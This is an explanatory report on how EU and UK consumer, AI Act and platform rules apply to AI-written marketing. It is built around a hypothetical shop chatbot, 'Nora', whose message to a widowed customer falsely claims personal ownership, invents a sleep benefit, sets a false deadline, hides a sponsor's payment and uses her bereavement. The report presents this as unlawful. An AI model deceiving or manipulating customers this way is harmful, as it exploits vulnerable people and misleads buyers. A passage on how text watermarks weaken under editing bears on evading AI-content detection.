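A trader makes a misleading omission by leaving out or hiding material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice when the context doesn't make it clear. Marta can see that a blanket shop wants to sell her a blanket, but not that one maker is paying the shop to choose its product for her, which she needs to know to judge the advice.

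The UCPD also counts as material any information that other EU laws require in advertising. One of those laws, the e-Commerce Directive, requires online advertising to identify the company on whose behalf it appears. If the maker's payment makes Nora's message partly the maker's advertising, the message should name both the maker and the shop.

The UCPD does not specifically require sellers to disclose that an AI wrote something. A lawyer could argue that the AI Act's new disclosure duties make AI authorship material information under the UCPD, but those duties apply to all chatbots and are not rules about advertising.

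In the US, the FTC requires advertisers to have evidence before they publish an objective claim, whereas the UCPD lets a court or authority demand evidence that the claim is accurate and treat it as false if the trader has none. A shop that published "as warm after fifty washes" on a guess, then ran a successful test before the hearing, would have a much better defense under the UCPD than under US law, though it would have risked the test failing.

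### The average consumer and *Compass Banca*

EU law describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (quoted in Lewis Silkin, *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test*, 2024). Judges can decide how this person would typically react without relying on a survey. In the US, an ad can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so the EU test gives less protection to people who read quickly or trust easily.

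Psychologists have long objected that real people are not so careful. The Court considered this objection in *Compass Banca*, a case about an Italian lender that offered customers a personal loan and an unrelated insurance policy together, with no break between signing the two contracts. Italy's consumer authority worried that customers would assume the loan depended on the insurance, and asked for a seven-day gap between the two signings. When the lender did not provide one, the authority treated its sales method as an aggressive practice.

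The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2024 that the average consumer can be well informed and still make decisions under constraints, including cognitive biases. One such bias is framing, in which the way a seller presents a choice changes what people prefer. But the mere risk that a bias will affect someone does not prove that a practice materially distorts consumers' behaviour, according to the summary of the judgment in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025). *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) calls the ruling a "cautious update" of the average consumer. Critics had hoped it would go further, especially on online selling, where companies design every step of the choice.

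The ruling makes evidence about real buyers more useful. A regulator has to show that a line such as "until midnight" would probably change an average customer's decision, not just argue that it exploits the fear of missing out. The shop may already have this evidence in its sales figures, if it sent half its customers the message with the deadline and the other half the message without it.

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), a practice materially distorts consumers' behaviour if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to make one they would not have made otherwise. Higher sales alone would not show this, because a clear and honest description can raise them too. The experiments on sponsored books come close to showing it, because some people gave up their book after learning why the chatbot had recommended it.

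### Customers who are easier to influence

When a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the test under the UCPD is how an average member of that group would react. The UCPD also protects a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of age, credulity, or mental or physical infirmity, if the trader could reasonably foresee that the practice would affect them, even if it was not aimed at them.

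Both rules are written for practices that reach a group, and personalisation makes the group harder to define. Nora's message went only to Marta. An authority could compare her with recently bereaved people, with people who sleep badly, or with all the shop's customers, and the message looks worse if she is compared with bereaved people than with all customers. The UCPD's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include bereavement, but under the European Commission's 2021 guidance the list is broad enough to cover people in difficult circumstances.

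The message may also be an aggressive practice, one that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. Courts must consider, among other factors, whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and the death of a husband surely qualifies.

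The shop may not have been "aware" of the death, since only software had processed the conversation. But the shop chose to let Nora keep personal details and use them in sales messages, so it would be odd if it could avoid responsibility by not reading them. It is more doubtful that the message put enough pressure on Marta, since she can ignore a single friendly message about an €80 blanket. Messages every evening that mentioned her husband would be a much clearer case, and persistent unwanted emails are on the UCPD's list of banned practices.

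### The blacklist

That list has more than thirty entries, each of which is unfair in all circumstances. An authority doesn't have to show that a listed practice would affect the average consumer's decision. Several entries matter for AI-written selling:

- **False deadlines.** A trader may not falsely claim that an offer will end very soon in order to rush a decision. Because the throw costs €80 every day, "until midnight" is the easiest part of Nora's message to challenge.
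- **Disguised advertising.** A trader may not pay for editorial content in the media to promote a product without making the payment clear. This covers a paid "ten best blankets" article, but probably not a message from a shop's own chatbot.
- **Paid ranking.** Anyone who provides search results must clearly disclose advertisements and payments for a higher position. Marta had not searched for anything. If she had asked Nora for a warm blanket and received a list with the Aldermoor on top, the ban could well apply, since its wording doesn't exclude results that arrive in a chat.
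- **Posing as a consumer.** Nora openly works for the shop, so "I have one at home myself" is a lie but not this kind of lie. It would be if the shop posted the same sentence on a sleep forum under an invented name.
- **Fake and misrepresented reviews.** The ban covers submitting false reviews, commissioning them, and misrepresenting real ones. If three of the shop's 500 reviews mentioned sleep and an LLM summarised them as "our customers sleep better", the summary would probably misrepresent the reviews even though all 500 were genuine.

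A trader also may not state that reviews come from real buyers without taking reasonable steps to check. A trader that publishes reviews must explain whether and how it makes sure they come from people who used or bought the product. The US review rule does not impose this duty on a site that only hosts reviews.

### Ads on platforms

If Marta had seen the offer on a social network, the Digital Services Act would also apply. An online platform must mark each ad clearly as an ad, in real time, and identify the company it promotes and, if different, whoever paid for it. It must also tell users the main reasons they are seeing the ad and how to change them. Platforms may not target ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health data, so a network could not use Marta's insomnia to select her for an ad for a blanket.

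These duties apply to platforms that publish other people's content, and small platforms are exempt. They do not cover a shop selling from its own website, or the shop's chatbot. The Digital Services Act also does not require a platform to reveal that an AI wrote an ad. Marta could learn that the Aldermoor's maker had paid for the ad and that the network had chosen her because of her age, without learning that an LLM had written a different text for every age group.

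The difference matters because these rules protect buyers least against the most personal sales messages. An ad on a social network comes with an explanation of its targeting, but Nora's message doesn't need one, even though it is based on something Marta said in private.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, which applies directly in every EU member state, bans a few uses of AI. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, and another covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025.

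The first ban closely follows the UCPD in requiring that the technique appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Unlike the UCPD, the AI Act also requires that the decision cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble gives important adverse effects on health or financial interests as examples of such harm. It also explains that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

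Nora's message probably meets every condition except harm. If Marta buys the throw, she loses at most €80 and gets a blanket that is less woolly than she expected. Most of the commercial experiments on AI persuasion involved even smaller stakes, such as a free e-book.

But harm can build up over time. A chatbot that knew Marta was lonely and sold her something every few days for a year could seriously damage her savings, and the ban could then apply even though no single purchase was large. The loss would be much larger if the chatbot sold loans or investments.

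### Telling people that they face an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give companies detailed examples. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under the first duty, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. If the blanket shop commissioned Nora and runs it under the shop's brand, the shop is the provider. If the shop subscribes to another company's chatbot and uses it unchanged, that company is the provider and the shop is a "deployer", with fewer duties.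 A company outside the EU has the same duties if it puts such a chatbot on the EU market.

An exception applies when the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the European Commission reads it very narrowly. Chatbots open to the general public can't rely on it, because their users include children, elderly people and others who may not realise they are dealing with an AI. The word "assistant" is too ambiguous to serve as a notice, and a notice hidden in the terms and conditions doesn't count. A human profile picture, like Nora's, makes the AI less obvious.

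Nora's message needs a notice even though Marta didn't start the conversation. The guidelines cover AI content that invites a human response, such as an email from an AI agent, which in their example has a label at the top. A newsletter that nobody can reply to probably falls outside this duty because there is no exchange. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders where people may express emotional distress, so a chatbot that brings up a customer's dead husband should give one.

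The notice would help Marta understand that Nora is software and so has no blanket at home, but it would not reveal the acrylic or the maker's payment. Under the guidelines, an AI agent should also disclose on whose behalf it is acting, but Nora could comply by naming only the shop.

The duty does not apply if an employee properly reviews the message and sends it as the person Marta is really dealing with. Having someone available to check the chatbot's messages is not enough. A shop could therefore have an LLM write every word without telling Marta, as long as an employee called Nora read the message carefully and sent it herself. This makes sense if the purpose is to tell people who they are talking to, but it does not help someone who wants to know who chose the words.

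### Invisible marks

The second duty in Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to put a machine-readable mark in the output and provide a way to detect it. This duty applies to the company that offers the writing tool, not to a shop that only uses it. An amendment to the AI Act in July 2026 gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply.

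The duty applies when an LLM rewrites a text in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning, but not when it corrects spelling or grammar, translates, or lightly polishes. If an LLM turns "warm throw, 70% wool" into a paragraph of sales copy, for example, the paragraph must be marked.

Marking a picture is fairly simple, but a short plain text has little room for a hidden mark. One method uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step and makes the LLM slightly more likely to choose words from one half. A detector that has the rule counts the words from that preferred half. In unmarked text they average 50% of the total. Suppose they average 65% in marked text. A marked message of 60 words, roughly the length of Nora's, would then average 39 preferred words instead of 30, but more than 1% of unmarked messages would score that high by chance. A marked text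 of 600 words would average 390 instead of 300, a count that unmarked text would almost never reach by chance. Editing the text weakens the signal further.

The European Commission requires only what is technically feasible, so a weak mark on a short message may still be lawful. Any mark would help Marta only if she suspected the message and ran it through a detector. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, reports that an Austrian industry guide makes the same distinction between the two kinds of disclosure, and concludes that an invisible mark can't replace a visible label where an ad needs one.

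### Visible labels on AI text

Deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must visibly disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. This rule does not cover ordinary marketing copy. The European Commission says, for example, that a company's advertisement or product description needs no label as long as it makes no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

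"A warm throw in 70% wool and 30% acrylic" therefore needs no label on the shop's website, even if an LLM wrote it. "Wool bedding improves your sleep and lowers your blood pressure" probably does, and so might "our wool has half the carbon footprint of cotton". Shops will find the boundary awkward, because it's hard to describe a mattress without mentioning backs or sleep, and the guidelines don't explain how strong a health claim has to be before it needs a label.

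Nora's message also mentions sleep, but it falls outside the duty for a different reason. The duty applies only to published text, meaning text that a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read. The European Commission excludes private correspondence and, in its examples, a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. The same health claim could therefore need a label on a product page but not in a private message that uses a widow's grief to sell her a blanket. A newsletter is harder to classify, because text can count as published even if only subscribers receive it.

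Text that would otherwise need an AI label doesn't need one if a human has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, including the facts. A spellcheck, a quick glance or a review by a second AI doesn't count. The person or company responsible must provide contact details that readers can easily find. The exception no longer applies if an AI rewrites the text after the reviewer has approved it.

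This is a sensible trade for buyers, who gain more from a checked health claim than from a label on an unchecked one. It also rewards the fact-checking that the researchers planned for the Wine Access newsletters. But the review has to be genuine, and a false claim that passes it is still illegal under the UCPD.

The rules for pictures are stricter. The same part of Article 50 requires deployers to label deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, and lists realistic human avatars and consumer goods as examples. Nora's photograph therefore probably needs a label, even though it doesn't show a specific real person, and a realistic AI picture of the Aldermoor on a sofa may need one too.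 New York's law covers Nora's photograph but not the picture of the Aldermoor.

If an advertising agency makes such a picture, it is usually responsible for labelling it. A shop that only commissions an ad, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer.

The Commission has also overseen a code of practice on marking and labelling, which companies can sign to show how they comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the final version appeared on 10 June and is voluntary. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes a public EU icon that deployers can use as a label, and spoken disclaimers for audio-only content. The code covers marks and visible labels, so signing it would not help the shop meet its duty to tell Marta that Nora is an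 AI.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the UCPD. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would move the UCPD's substance into a regulation, which applies directly instead of through 27 national laws, and add nearly twenty specific duties for digital selling. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions on the proposal. The UCPD remains in force for now.

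*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes the new duties, which cover manipulative design, addictive features, influencer marketing, subscriptions, personalised prices and AI agents that act for consumers. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 per person in the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves.

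The main tests for Nora's message would probably change little, because the proposal keeps the substance of the UCPD. Enforcement may change more. Austrian and Irish authorities would apply the same text to the message, and a separate proposal in the package would revise how national authorities work together on cross-border cases.

Marta might also send her own AI agent to choose a blanket. The UCPD protects consumers, defined as natural persons, and its test is what an average consumer would decide. An AI agent is not a natural person and can be misled by different tricks, such as the inflated descriptions that AI sellers wrote for AI buyers in the market for software tools. An authority could argue that deceiving Marta's agent deceives Marta, but the average consumer test was not designed for that. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its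 Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal gives people enough protection in relation to AI agents and personalised prices.

### UK rules on unfair selling

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had implemented the UCPD. Lewis Silkin describes the new provisions as equivalent, with the same categories of misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, and the same average consumer standard. The "pure merino wool" claim and the false deadline would be just as unlawful if Marta lived in Leeds.

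Some of the differences would help her. The UK Act recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity, so she could rely on her bereavement, which the EU list leaves out. The UK is also stricter about "invitations to purchase", which are messages that give a product and a price. Leaving required information, such as delivery charges, out of one is unfair even if nobody can show that the omission would have changed the buyer's decision.

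The UK's ban on fake reviews goes further than the EU's. In the UK, a company that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent fake ones, whether or not it has promised readers that the reviews are genuine. The UK also bans offering traders a service that facilitates fake reviews. A general writing assistant would probably not count as such a service, but a tool like Rytr's might.

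The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces these rules, advises in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The shop could not blame Nora's developer for the invented remark about sleep.

The UK requires less disclosure than the EU. The CMA tells businesses to disclose that customers are dealing with an AI if knowing this might affect their decisions, which resembles the US test of whether a fact is material. Marta probably has a good case, because Nora claimed to own the blanket and used what Marta had said about her husband to sound like a sympathetic friend. A customer who only asks a chatbot for a blanket's dimensions has a much weaker case.

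The CMA's advice is more useful on hidden payments. In one of its examples, a comparison service that uses an AI agent to find deals for customers should disclose how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The phrase "the best match for you" omits that information. According to Ashurst, the CMA considers it likely to be unlawful for an AI agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in a way that harms their economic interests. The harm doesn't have to be significant, so this standard could apply to an €80 blanket. It may not apply if the agent steered a shopper to an equally good product at the same price.

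The CMA also expects businesses to have someone with suitable experience review AI-generated marketing regularly, and to correct problems quickly. The review can be of a sample, since a shop that sends millions of messages couldn't read them all in advance. A monthly check of a few hundred of Nora's messages would soon find the false deadline.

### The UK advertising regulator

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the UK advertising industry funds, rules on complaints about individual ads. Its codes apply equally to ads made by people and by AI, and they contain no general duty to disclose the use of AI. In 2025 guidance, the ASA suggested that advertisers ask whether people would be misled without a disclosure and, if so, whether a disclosure would clear up the misunderstanding or contradict the ad.

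The second question addresses a weakness in Pennsylvania's law. If an AI-made picture shows a thick blanket and the real blanket is thin, a label won't correct the false impression, so the advertiser has to change the picture.

The ASA can't impose fines. It can require an advertiser to withdraw or change an ad, and it can publicise its ruling. It can also refer uncooperative companies to the authorities that enforce the law.

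### Fines and enforcement

Pinsent Masons notes that the CMA has been able to fine companies directly under the new Act since April 2025. The maximum penalties in the EU and UK depend heavily on a company's size. The table shows the maximums for a shop with an annual turnover of €500,000 or £500,000, all of it in the country where the shop broke the law.

| Law | How the law sets the maximum | Maximum for this shop |
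|---|---|---|
| UCPD, in a coordinated action by several EU countries | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | At least €20,000 |
| AI Act, transparency duties | For small companies, the lower of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover | €15,000 |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | For small companies, the lower of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover | €35,000 |
| UK consumer law | The higher of £300,000 and 10% of worldwide turnover | £300,000 |

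For a large company, the AI Act uses the higher figure instead of the lower one. A retailer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million for failing to tell customers about its chatbot. In the UK, a retailer with a turnover of £10 billion could face a fine of up to £1 billion for misleading customers. Authorities have to keep fines proportionate, so a fine for a single message like Nora's would be far smaller.

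The UCPD also requires member states to let buyers harmed by unfair practices claim compensation and, where relevant, get a lower price or end the contract. Marta could ask for some of her €80 back because of the acrylic, without waiting for an authority to act.

The CMA opened its first consumer cases under the new powers in November 2025. It investigated eight companies over online pricing and sales tactics, including fees added late in the checkout and misleading time limits on offers. A false deadline like Nora's is the same kind of tactic, although those cases did not depend on who or what had written the sales text.

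In June 2025, Italy's consumer authority opened an investigation under unfair-practice law into DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot developer, for allegedly failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could produce false information. DeepSeek settled by promising better warnings. The case concerned what a company told people about its own chatbot, not a chatbot selling another company's goods.
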